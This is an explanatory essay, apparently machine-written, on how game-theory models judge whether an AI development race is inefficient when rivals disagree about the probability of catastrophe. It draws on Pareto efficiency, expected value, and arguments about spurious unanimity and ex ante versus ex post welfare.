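# Judging whether an AI race is inefficient when the rivals disagree about the risk of catastrophe

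## What does it mean to call an AI race inefficient?

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build more capable artificial intelligence first. A participant can gain speed by moving people and money away from safety work, but if its rival does the same, both develop a riskier technology sooner. Here, "race" means only the outcome in which both rivals speed up at the expense of safety. The alternative is mutual care, in which both develop AI at a slower, safer pace.

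In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theory paper that starts from this proposal, describes an obstacle to it. Each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. When every firm reasons this way, they all race, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. Economists call this outcome inefficient. Whether a given AI race is inefficient depends a good deal on how likely it is to end in disaster, and rivals may disagree about that likelihood.

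### Waste and danger

People who object to a race may mean that it is wasteful, or they may mean that it is too dangerous.

A race is wasteful to the extent that the racers spend their effort on a prize that one side can gain only by taking it from the other. The idea goes back at least to 1906, when the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, quoted in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, observed that people put some of their effort into producing goods and the rest into appropriating goods that others have produced. Gordon Tullock worked out how appropriation wastes resources in a 1967 paper on tariffs, monopolies and theft. Econlib illustrates his point with a car break-in in which thieves smashed a window and took two wallets. The thieves gained the cash that the owners lost, but nobody gained from the broken window. Nobody gains, either, from the time that people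 spend on stealing and on guarding against it. The effort in a race is rarely all of this kind, since the engineers who are trying to get ahead also produce a technology that other people use.

The complaint about danger is that a race adds a risk that everyone bears. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls this risk non-excludable because a developer that wins by rushing faces the same loss of control as everyone else. Each racer counts only its own share of the harm, so it accepts more risk than the group would choose. Economists call the harm that its choice imposes on others an externality.

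The two complaints are connected. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) separates the contest for commercial leadership from the "hazard externality", the part of the danger that a lab creates but does not bear. In the paper's illustrative model, three racing labs get through the "takeoff" period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. If the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent at full speed, removing the contest before the externality closes 69 percent of the gap in that probability between racing and the common rule. The share depends on which is removed first, and the average over both orders is 44 percent. In this model, then, a large part of the danger comes from the contest for commercial leadership.

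Still, the complaints need different evidence. An analyst can show that a race is wasteful by looking at what the rivals spend and who gains from it, but needs a probability of catastrophe to show that it is too dangerous.

### Equilibrium and efficiency

CORE Econ explains both ideas with two farmers, Anil and Bala, who must each choose between a mild method of pest control and a pesticide named Toxic Tide. If both use the mild method, each gets a payoff of 3. If both use the pesticide, each gets 2. If only one uses the pesticide, that farmer gets 4 and the other gets 1.

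Anil does better with the pesticide whatever Bala does. He gets 4 instead of 3 if Bala holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if Bala uses it. Bala is in the same position, so both use it and get 2 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, because neither farmer can do better by changing only his own choice. Yet both would do better if both held back, since each would then get 3. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in 1950 had two colleagues at the RAND Corporation play such a game a hundred times.

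One outcome Pareto-dominates another if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative dominates it. The farmers' equilibrium is inefficient because 3 each dominates 2 each. But the outcome in which Anil alone uses the pesticide is efficient, however unfair it looks, because any change would make Anil worse off. Anil prefers that outcome (4 for Anil, 1 for Bala) to 3 each, while Bala prefers 3 each, so the Pareto criterion ranks neither above the other.

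Under this definition, an outcome is inefficient only in comparison with a feasible alternative, meaning one the parties could have had. For an AI race, the natural comparison is mutual care. If the rivals had no way to slow down together, say because neither could check what the other was doing, their race would be regrettable but not inefficient in this sense.

When the Pareto criterion doesn't rank two outcomes, economists who want a ranking use a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's well-being into one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives its general form as W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where Uᵢ(x) is the utility of person i in situation x. The simplest version adds the utilities up. For the farmers, the sum is 6 if both hold back, 5 if one uses the pesticide and 4 if both do, so every outcome has a rank. Adding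 utilities requires an extra assumption, that one unit for Anil is worth as much as one unit for Bala. If utility only measures what each person prefers, it is not obvious what that comparison means.

### Expected value and subjective probability

Unlike the farmers, countries and firms in an AI race don't know what they will get, so they have to compare choices by expected value. The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the chance of rain were 40 percent,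 leaving it would have an expected value of 6, and the walker should leave it at home, even with the same tastes.

Any figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least partly a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes that the catastrophe will happen. Nobody has records of past AI catastrophes to consult, whereas a forecaster estimating the chance of rain has records of many similar days. One traditional way to define subjective probability is by betting. If someone regards 10 pence as the fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if an event occurs, their degree of belief in the event is 10 percent, provided that money is worth the same to them whether or not the event occurs.

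This betting definition of probability is hard to apply to catastrophe, because the winner may be unable to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* mentions a man who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Defining probability by the price a person regards as fair, whether or not they ever bet, solves this problem, but people can still disagree. Subjective probabilities are usually required only to be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of the probability calculus. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent can both be coherent.

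### A race between two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) combine these concepts in a small model. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff of A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later.

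If both countries choose the same pace, each wins with probability one half. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected harm c from misuse, loss of control or war.

Abraham and colleagues leave c as a single number, but we can split it into the size of the loss and the catastrophe probability q, which is the chance of a disaster that harms everyone if the race goes ahead. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and each side would lose 400 in a catastrophe, so that c = 400q. These are round figures for easy arithmetic, not estimates. Country 1's expected payoffs are then as follows, and country 2's mirror them.

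| Choices | Expected payoff to country 1 | With the illustrative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful (mutual care) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 |
| Country 1 accelerates, country 2 is careful | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 84 − 400q |
| Country 1 is careful, country 2 accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 36 − 400q |
| Both accelerate (the race) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 60 − 400q |

What should country 1 do if it expects country 2 to be careful? By accelerating it raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 24. It also brings on the cost c. So it accelerates if

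(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

which with these numbers means 24 > 400q, or q below 6 percent.

Now suppose country 1 expects country 2 to accelerate. The harm c then occurs whatever country 1 does, so c drops out of the comparison, and accelerating is better by 24 at any value of q. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result in a different model of a race to be first. In that model, a catastrophe cost that all players bear alike cancels out of each player's decision, so a bigger catastrophe does not deter anyone. In the RAND game, the result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. If a second accelerating country added enough to the danger, country 1 could have reason to hold back.

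Below 6 percent, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, where each country accelerates no matter what it expects of the other. Above 6 percent, it is a coordination game. The race is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual care, because a country that trusts its rival to be careful has no reason to accelerate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a game of this second kind, which it calls a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that adding existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

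An AI race that is a prisoner's dilemma is harder to escape than one that is not, because the danger is small relative to the prize. It also does less harm. At a q of 2 percent, where the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side loses 8 by racing. At 20 percent, where it is not, each side loses 80.

### What the verdict rests on

In both regimes the race is Pareto inefficient relative to mutual care, since 60 is more than 60 − 400q whenever q is above zero. This verdict is easy to reach because, leaving catastrophe aside, the two payoffs in the model add up to 120 whoever accelerates, so speed only moves value from one country to the other. The race brings no benefit that mutual care lacks, such as earlier medical advances, so the break-even probability, at which the two outcomes have equal expected total welfare, is zero.

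The model also contains no waste, so if q were zero, the race would give each side 60, the same as mutual care. If duplicated effort lowered each country's payoff from accelerating by 10, the race would be worth 50 − 400q to each, and even a government that saw no danger would have to agree that it was inefficient.

Whether a race is inefficient can depend on the alternative it is compared with. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, compares racing with an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence. In that model too, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game as the risk rises. But if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, both sides prefer racing to stopping when the risk is very low. Similarly, with the RAND numbers, if each country got 0 when neither built AGI, both would prefer the race as long as q was below 15 percent.

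The arithmetic so far uses the same q for both countries, and Abraham and colleagues assume that the two perceive the risks alike. Suppose instead that country 1 puts q at 1 percent and country 2 puts it at 10 percent. For country 1, c is 4. It expects 80 from accelerating against a careful rival and 60 from mutual care, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. For country 2, c is 40. It expects only 44 from accelerating against a careful rival, so it is in a coordination game. If country 2 knows how country 1 ranks the outcomes, it will expect country 1 to accelerate. It will then accelerate too, because by its own figures the race is worth 20 and being careful alone is worth −4.

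The race is worth 56 to each side if country 1 is right about the danger and 20 to each side if country 2 is right, so the total is either 112 or 40. If each country's payoff is calculated with its own probability, the total is 76, which neither country believes is correct. The two probabilities give two payoff tables, which differ for every outcome except mutual care.

With these payoffs, both countries still rank mutual care above the race. Once the race offers some benefit, a country with a small q can see it as worthwhile while a country with a large q sees it as reckless. Adding up their utilities does not settle the matter. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a planner who maximizes expected social welfare and respects people's preferences about risky prospects must use a weighted sum of their utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this result becomes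 an impossibility theorem when individuals' beliefs may differ.

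## Whose probability of catastrophe do the current race models use?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modeled several teams that trade safety for speed. In their model, the chance of disaster depends only on the winning team's level of safety. They found that knowing more about one another's progress can lead the teams to take more risk.

The models of 2025 and 2026 add profits, timing and market structure, but almost all of them, like that early work, have every player use the same probability of disaster for any given set of choices. When such a model implies that a race is inefficient, that conclusion depends on a probability the modeler chose.

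### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If more firms share the same pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms still race.

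Wioletta Dziuda argues in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would do that because the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same thing happens in the two-country game from RAND (2025), with the illustrative payoffs of the previous section. At a catastrophe probability (q) of 20 percent, the race is worth −20 to each country, but a country that stays careful while its rival accelerates gets −44. Someone who puts q at 2 percent would value the same race at 52.

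According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer, because developers can put them toward both speed and safety. So a government that wants to restrict computing power needs to know whether AGI has positive or negative expected value to the firms, which depends on how likely doom is.

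In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan reaches a similar result by looking at timing. Two states can each deploy AGI at any moment. Let V be the economic value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and D the loss that each state suffers in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first expects

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

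and the state that follows expects −(1 − π)D. The loss from catastrophe drops out of the comparison, so the state prefers to lead as soon as πV is greater than I.

The probability of a catastrophe still affects this decision through π, and it matters even more for whether deployment is worthwhile. Suppose I is 10 and D is 400. If π is 90 percent, a state prefers leading to following once V is above 11, but it expects a net gain only once V is above 56. Between these values, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", it deploys at an expected loss. If π is 99 percent, the region runs only from about 10 to 14. A state that deploys an AGI worth 30 therefore expects a loss if it puts π at 90 percent and a gain if it puts π at 99 percent.

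### How much danger makes a race inefficient

In the models so far, a state or firm may expect to lose by racing. We can't judge from this whether mutual care would be better, because rivals can expect to gain from a race and still gain less than they would from mutual care. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh directly compare the two in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

Two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, up to a top speed of 1. Safety advances at a fixed speed, g, below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives if it has not happened yet. Disaster ends both firms' profits for good. In the race, both firms develop at top speed. Under "pacing", this model's version of mutual care, both keep level with safety and face no risk.

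A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the race is the only equilibrium when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). When this hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and the race is not. Both are equilibria when it is between these two values.

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses less profit growth when both firms slow down than when it slows down alone. When both switch from racing to pacing, each gives up some growth of its own but suffers less from the other's growth, so its profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α, so the hazard must be larger to make slowing down worthwhile.

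One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets g at 0.5, α at 2, β at 1 and the discount rate at 3. With a constant hazard, their formulas give the following values, in multiples of each firm's initial profit rate.

| Hazard | Value of the race to each firm | Value of pacing to each firm | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Race only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Race or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

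At a hazard of 0.9, the firms can get stuck in a race that both would like to leave. At 0.3, both earn more by racing, so they are not stuck, and if they discount the future heavily enough, racing also maximizes their total profit. The verdict on the race changes at a hazard of 0.5, even if the firms' rivalry stays the same.

In Gan's model of three labs, the labs always do better under a common rule than in a race, but the size of the advantage depends on the hazard. Gan measures each lab's incentive with a "hurdle", the reduction in hazard that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, which only compensates the lab for receiving the payoff later. For a racing lab, the hazard externality triples the hurdle to 0.75 percent, and the contest for commercial leadership adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of 8.25 percent,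 about 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

Gan's main case assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe if the labs develop at full speed. The common rule reduces it to about 6 percent, a gap of 69 percentage points. The lower case assumes a full-speed probability of 25 percent, which the rule reduces to about 4 percent, a gap of 21 points. Gan refits the model for each case so that racing labs still put half of their computing power into capability research. Below a full-speed probability of about 12 percent, no refit can do this, because racing at that pace isn't an equilibrium in any contest, however sensitive to speed. The calibration therefore can't describe an industry that races this fast while believing that the risk is 5 percent.

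### Whose losses count

The probability of a catastrophe has to be multiplied by a loss, and these models mostly count the losses of the racers.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only loss from a disaster is the two firms' future profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took account of any social losses. Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' combined payoff. Gan distinguishes this from a social optimum because it leaves out the labs' customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that believable commitments to slow down can leave all participants better off, but here too the participants are the firms in the race.

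The distinction matters because the firms' joint interest can differ from the public's. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competition with joint-profit maximization, in which the firms choose deployment dates as if they were one company. It finds that competition can cause harmful early deployment even where a single profit-maximizing company would have the same incentives as society. Competition can also delay deployment too long, when each firm waits to learn from its rivals' experiments.

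Tan's benchmark is a planner who adds up both states' payoffs. Each state counts only its own loss of D, while the planner counts 2D, so the states deploy too early even if each fully counts its own loss. This benchmark is broader than the profits of two firms, since a state's loss can include harm to its citizens, but it still leaves out countries outside the race.

The race in the first row of the table is therefore efficient for the two firms, but it may be very inefficient once the analysis includes people who would lose their lives rather than profits. Those people might also gain from faster progress, for example through better medicine. The analyst still needs a probability of catastrophe to weigh the possible losses against the possible gains.

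### One number for everyone

All of these papers vary the danger, but none of them covers disagreement about it. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, everyone in the model agrees on 25 percent. If one lab believed 75 percent and its rival believed 25 percent, the benefit of a common rule would be 69 points according to the first lab and 21 according to the second. Running the model at 50 percent would give a third answer, based on a probability that neither lab accepts.

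The labs' behavior would change as well. Raising a common hazard from 0.3 to 0.9 would move both firms in the table from the first row to the second, where they could agree to pace. But suppose firm A believes the hazard is 0.3 and firm B believes it is 0.9. Then B thinks pacing would benefit both firms, while A thinks it would cost them both money, and an agreement would not hold. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that a firm can secure at least the value of the race by racing, whatever its rival does. By A's estimate, that value is 0.43, compared with 0.40 from keeping to the agreement.

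The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom and see how the type of game changes. This helps readers work out what follows from their own view, but not what happens when two racers disagree about the probability.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the RAND game leaves out differing perceptions of the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race toward superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both, and the loss from a catastrophe is one objective number. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once that loss reaches about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. Above about 8.9 times that value,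 each state would pause even if the other raced.

Roussel and colleagues then argue that the *perceived* cost has been rising, which would make a pause more likely. They cite expert statements, opinion polls (mostly American) and government initiatives. But a single cost can't represent two rival states when only one has become more fearful. They leave differing beliefs about the cost to future work, and expect such differences to affect whether a pause is rational.

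### The most reckless player

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets the players differ in how much they want to win, but not in what they believe. The argument seems as if it should apply to differing beliefs too.

Each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. A looser restriction makes the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level it causes a catastrophe for everyone. F(x) is the probability that looseness level x causes a catastrophe. The loosest choice determines the danger for all players. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each player, surviving without winning is worth 0, and winning is worth v, which may differ between players.

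If a player that is stricter than its loosest rival loosens its restrictions to match, its chance of winning goes up and the danger stays the same, because the rival's restrictions already determine the danger. So in any equilibrium in pure strategies, where nobody randomizes, all players choose the same level of restriction.

The most reckless player, the one with the highest v, has the most to gain from going looser than the shared level. That level can be an equilibrium only if this player is content to stay at it, in which case everyone else is too. The most reckless player alone therefore determines which levels of risk are possible, and making everyone else more cautious achieves nothing. The loosest possible level is always an equilibrium, since nobody can reduce the danger alone.

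The resulting risk can be large even if nobody cares much about winning. Suppose there are two players for whom a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the danger rises in proportion to looseness. If a player's chance of winning depends on the third power of its technology's strength, Polborn's formula gives a catastrophe probability of 6.7 percent in the safest equilibrium. If it depends on the thirtieth power, a slight advantage is nearly decisive, and the probability is 42 percent.

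Suppose all players value winning equally but disagree about the danger, so player i has its own function Fᵢ. The first step of the argument still works. Any player that is stricter than its loosest rival, and doesn't think a catastrophe is certain, gains by matching that rival.

The second step needs more care. Let x be the shared level, y a looser one, and s the chance of winning for a player that moves from x to y alone. Player i stays at x if

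[1 − Fᵢ(x)]v/N − Fᵢ(x) ≥ [1 − Fᵢ(y)]sv − Fᵢ(y).

Adding 1 to both sides and rearranging gives

(1 − Fᵢ(y)) / (1 − Fᵢ(x)) ≤ (1 + v/N) / (1 + sv).

The left side is the probability that y is safe if x is safe, and the right side is the same for every player. So a player's temptation depends on how much *extra* danger it sees in going from x to y, and can't be determined from its estimate of the total danger alone.

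This can make the more worried player the more reckless one. In the two-player example with the third power, loosening restrictions by 20 percent raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 63 percent. That is worth doing unless the move has at least a 1.3 percent chance of turning a safe outcome into a catastrophe. Suppose player A thinks the risk of catastrophe is already 30 percent and would rise to 30.5 percent. The increase is 0.5 points out of a 70 percent chance of safety, or 0.7 percent, so A loosens. Player B thinks the risk is only 1 percent but would rise to 3 percent. That increase is 2 points out of 99, or 2 percent, so B does not loosen. A's estimate of the current risk is 30 times B's, yet A makes the race worse because A thinks most of the risk is already present and loosening would add little.

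So Polborn's result holds only in part. When the players agree about the risk, the one who most wants to win is the most tempted to go further at every level, but when they disagree, A might be the most tempted at one level and B at another. A single player then decides at every level only if that player always sees the least extra danger in going further.

An optimist can be such a player. Suppose both players think the danger rises in proportion to looseness, but the pessimist thinks every level of looseness is ten times as dangerous as the optimist does. The optimist then determines the safest equilibrium, and the 6.7 percent is the optimist's estimate of the risk there. The pessimist puts that risk at 67 percent but still has no reason to be stricter alone.

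These two would agree that the race is inefficient. By their own estimates, the race is worth −0.02 to the optimist and −0.65 to the pessimist. If both imposed very strict restrictions, each would still have an even chance of winning, but would face almost no risk and have a payoff of nearly 0.05. They agree because, in this model, stronger technology helps a player only by giving that player an advantage over its rival. When both loosen their restrictions, the risk rises and neither gains anything in return. If stronger AI also produced more for everyone, the optimist could prefer the race.

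### A race between states that disagree

One recent model does contain openly different beliefs. In an extension of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, each state thinks that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Write π₁ for the probability that a state gives to its own AGI being safe and π₂ for the probability it gives to its rival's. Leading is then better than following by

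π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂).

The size of the catastrophe now matters, and it makes the state *more* eager to deploy first. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose again that I is 10 and D is 400, and that the state thinks its own AGI is 95 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 90 percent. The premium is 20, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would rather deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified racing by presenting their own company as the safer developer.

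Tan concludes that the saviour premium speeds up the race and raises the overall risk. Both states could accept this, because in the model more research time makes any AGI safer, but they would disagree about the size of the expected loss. A planner who counts ruin as 2D, or 800, expects a loss of 40 if the first state deploys and that state's own estimate is right. If the second state views its rival the way the first does, it puts that loss at 80.

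This is a disagreement about whose AGI is safer, and the states may be equally worried about AGI in general. They could instead disagree about the risk from any AGI, whoever builds it, with one state putting the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and the other at 10 percent. Neither state then sees a saviour premium, and the size of the catastrophe again doesn't affect either decision. If AGI is worth 30, both states want to deploy first. The optimistic state expects to gain about 16 by deploying first, while the pessimistic state expects to lose 23 but would expect to lose 40 if its rival deployed first. A planner who adds up both states' payoffs gets a total expected gain of about 12 using the optimistic state's probability and a total expected loss of 63 using the pessimistic state's.

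## If both sides want to race, does that make the race efficient?

Two rivals can both prefer a race to mutual care, for instance because each expects to win. Economists usually compare such outcomes with the own-belief Pareto test, which applies the Pareto criterion using each party's own probabilities. By this test, a race that both rivals prefer is better than mutual care, and an outsider who calls it inefficient is overruling both of them.

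The test is hard to dispute when people agree about the facts, but when they disagree, they may want the same thing only because at least one of them is wrong.

### Trading fruit and betting on oil

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares two trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have one apple and one banana. Alice likes one apple as much as two bananas, and Bob likes one banana as much as two apples. They swap, so Alice ends up with both apples and Bob with both bananas.

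In the second, Ann and Bill have one dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They bet their dollars on it. Neither minds risk, so each values the bet at its expected payout.

The same algebra describes both trades. Let x₁ be the number of apples a person has, or the dollars that person will have if oil is expensive. Let x₂ be the number of bananas, or the dollars if oil is cheap. Then

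u(Alice or Ann) = ⅔x₁ + ⅓x₂

u(Bob or Bill) = ⅓x₁ + ⅔x₂.

Everyone starts with one unit of each good, which they value at 1. After the trades, Alice and Ann each have two units of the first good, and Bob and Bill each have two units of the second. Each person values their new holdings at 4/3, so both trades pass the own-belief Pareto test.

In the fruit trade, though, the fractions measure tastes, so Alice can be right to prefer apples while Bob is right to prefer bananas. In the oil bet, they are probabilities of the same event, so Ann and Bill can't both be right. Their expected payouts add up to $2.67, although they have only $2 between them. If the chance of expensive oil is p, Ann's side of the bet is worth 2p dollars and Bill's is worth 2(1 − p) dollars. These always add up to $2, so one person's expected gain is the other's expected loss.

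This objection relies on the point that people can sensibly debate probabilities and try to persuade one another. It does not require a true probability that someone could look up, and Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler say they would use one if it existed. They also do not assume that gamblers are foolish, since Ann and Bill both meet the strictest standards of rational choice.

A deal between people who disagree can still be sound. In another example from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose a $1 million investment if it failed. She thinks the chance of success is 90 percent, but she doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks it is 30 percent. He invests the $1 million in return for half the profit, and by his own estimate he expects to gain $0.8 million. He would want the deal even more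 if he shared Agnes's estimate, and she would still want it if she shared his, because she risks nothing. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler base their no-betting Pareto test on the difference between deals that a shared belief could justify and deals that need a disagreement.

### The duel and the bridge

The oil bet only moves money from one person to another. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe an agreement that will kill someone. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, and either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. A man who thinks he will win with probability p expects

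p − 5(1 − p)

from the duel, which is positive if p is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. Both men are at least 85 percent sure of winning, so each expects to gain at least 0.1 by fighting.

The chances of winning that the two men give themselves add up to at least 170 percent. If they shared a single estimate, at most one of them would want to fight. The duel still ranks above no duel under the own-belief Pareto test. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler conclude only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that someone should stop it.

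They call such an agreement "spurious unanimity", Philippe Mongin's term for agreement on a choice that exists only because the parties hold incompatible beliefs or because their differences cancel out. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which Mongin wrote in 1997, illustrates it with a bridge between two countries. L is poor and traditional, and its neighbor T is modernizing fast. Some people in L look forward to the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many products, people and techniques from T that L's traditional way of life will disappear. The others cherish that way of life. They think L is too small to interest T's businesses, so they expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. An international organization will pay for the bridge if the people of L agree, and they all do.

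Mongin also gives the example in symbols, using an event E and two outcomes, c and c′. The first person prefers c and thinks E is more likely than not, while the second prefers c′ and thinks E is less likely than not. Option a produces c if E happens and c′ if it doesn't, and option b does the reverse. Each person thinks a is more likely to produce the outcome they want, so both choose a. Mongin shows that, in the standard model of choice under uncertainty, there are infinitely many such cases whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

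Mongin argues that an outsider should discount these agreements because people's wanting the bridge is not by itself enough reason to favor it. The outsider also has to look at why they want it, and the two camps' reasons contradict each other. The bridge may still be a good idea, but an outsider can support it only by siding with one camp.

Mongin thinks the problem can arise even without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first result, the other only the second, and each wants its own result enough to accept both. Mongin would discount this agreement too. This is more radical than the objection to the oil bet, because nobody here is wrong about anything. Objecting to a race that both sides want requires only the narrower claim about incompatible beliefs.

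Spurious unanimity can also affect the choice of rules. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) imagine supporters and opponents of an amendment who all back a two-thirds voting rule because each camp believes more than two thirds of voters are on its side. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives an example closer to an arms race, in which two sides agree to go to war when both are confident.

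### Before and after the uncertainty is resolved

The own-belief Pareto test is *ex ante*, meaning that it evaluates a choice by what each person expects before anyone knows the result. An *ex post* test evaluates the choice by how well off people are once the result is known.

Starr (1973), in *Optimal Production and Allocation Under Uncertainty*, calls an allocation an "Arrow optimum", after the economist Kenneth Arrow, if it is Pareto efficient in terms of the utility people expect. An allocation is an ex post Pareto optimum if it is Pareto efficient given what actually happened. Starr shows that the two can conflict even in a perfectly competitive market.

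Suppose that Carla and Dev trade grain today for promises of grain if there is a drought next year. Carla thinks the chance of a drought is 50 percent, and Dev thinks it is 25 percent. They trade until both would give up the same amount of grain today for one more promised bushel. Because Dev thinks the promise is half as likely to pay out, they stop when a bushel in a drought, measured in today's grain, would be worth twice as much to him as to her. If the drought comes, Dev therefore has too little grain and Carla has too much. Both would have been better off if Dev had given up more grain beforehand for a larger promise.

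Starr proves that an Arrow optimum can be an ex post optimum only if people's beliefs about the event that occurs are "universally similar", meaning that there is a single probability they could all have held and had no reason to choose differently. He thinks expectations are the wrong goal because people care about the satisfaction they actually get.

Peter Hammond took up the same distinction in *Ex-ante and ex-post welfare optimality under uncertainty* (1981). Mongin cites Hammond as an example of an "ex post school", which rejects the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects when people's probabilities differ but keeps it for final outcomes. Despite the school's name, its method is meant to be used before the uncertainty is resolved. A planner uses each person's own values for the outcomes, but weighs the outcomes with the same probabilities for everyone. In an AI race, such a planner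 would accept each country's own view of how much winning is worth, but would apply the same catastrophe probability to both. Mongin objects that the school doesn't say where this probability should come from.

If everyone agrees on the probabilities, a planner doesn't have to choose between the ex ante and ex post criteria. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the two are compatible under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, where people have to form their own.

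### Why a planner cannot follow every agreement

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 applies to lotteries with known probabilities. Suppose each person i ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function Uᵢ, and the planner ranks them by the expected value of U₀. If the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is, then

U₀ = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where each aᵢ is the weight on one person's utility and b is a constant. Slightly stronger conditions make all the weights positive.

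Now let each person have their own probabilities, Pᵢ. Person i values an option f at

Σₛ Pᵢ(s)Uᵢ(f(s)),

the utility of f in each possible state of the world s, weighted by how likely person i thinks that state is. The planner is coherent if its rankings all follow from the same kind of formula, with one probability P₀ and one utility function U₀.

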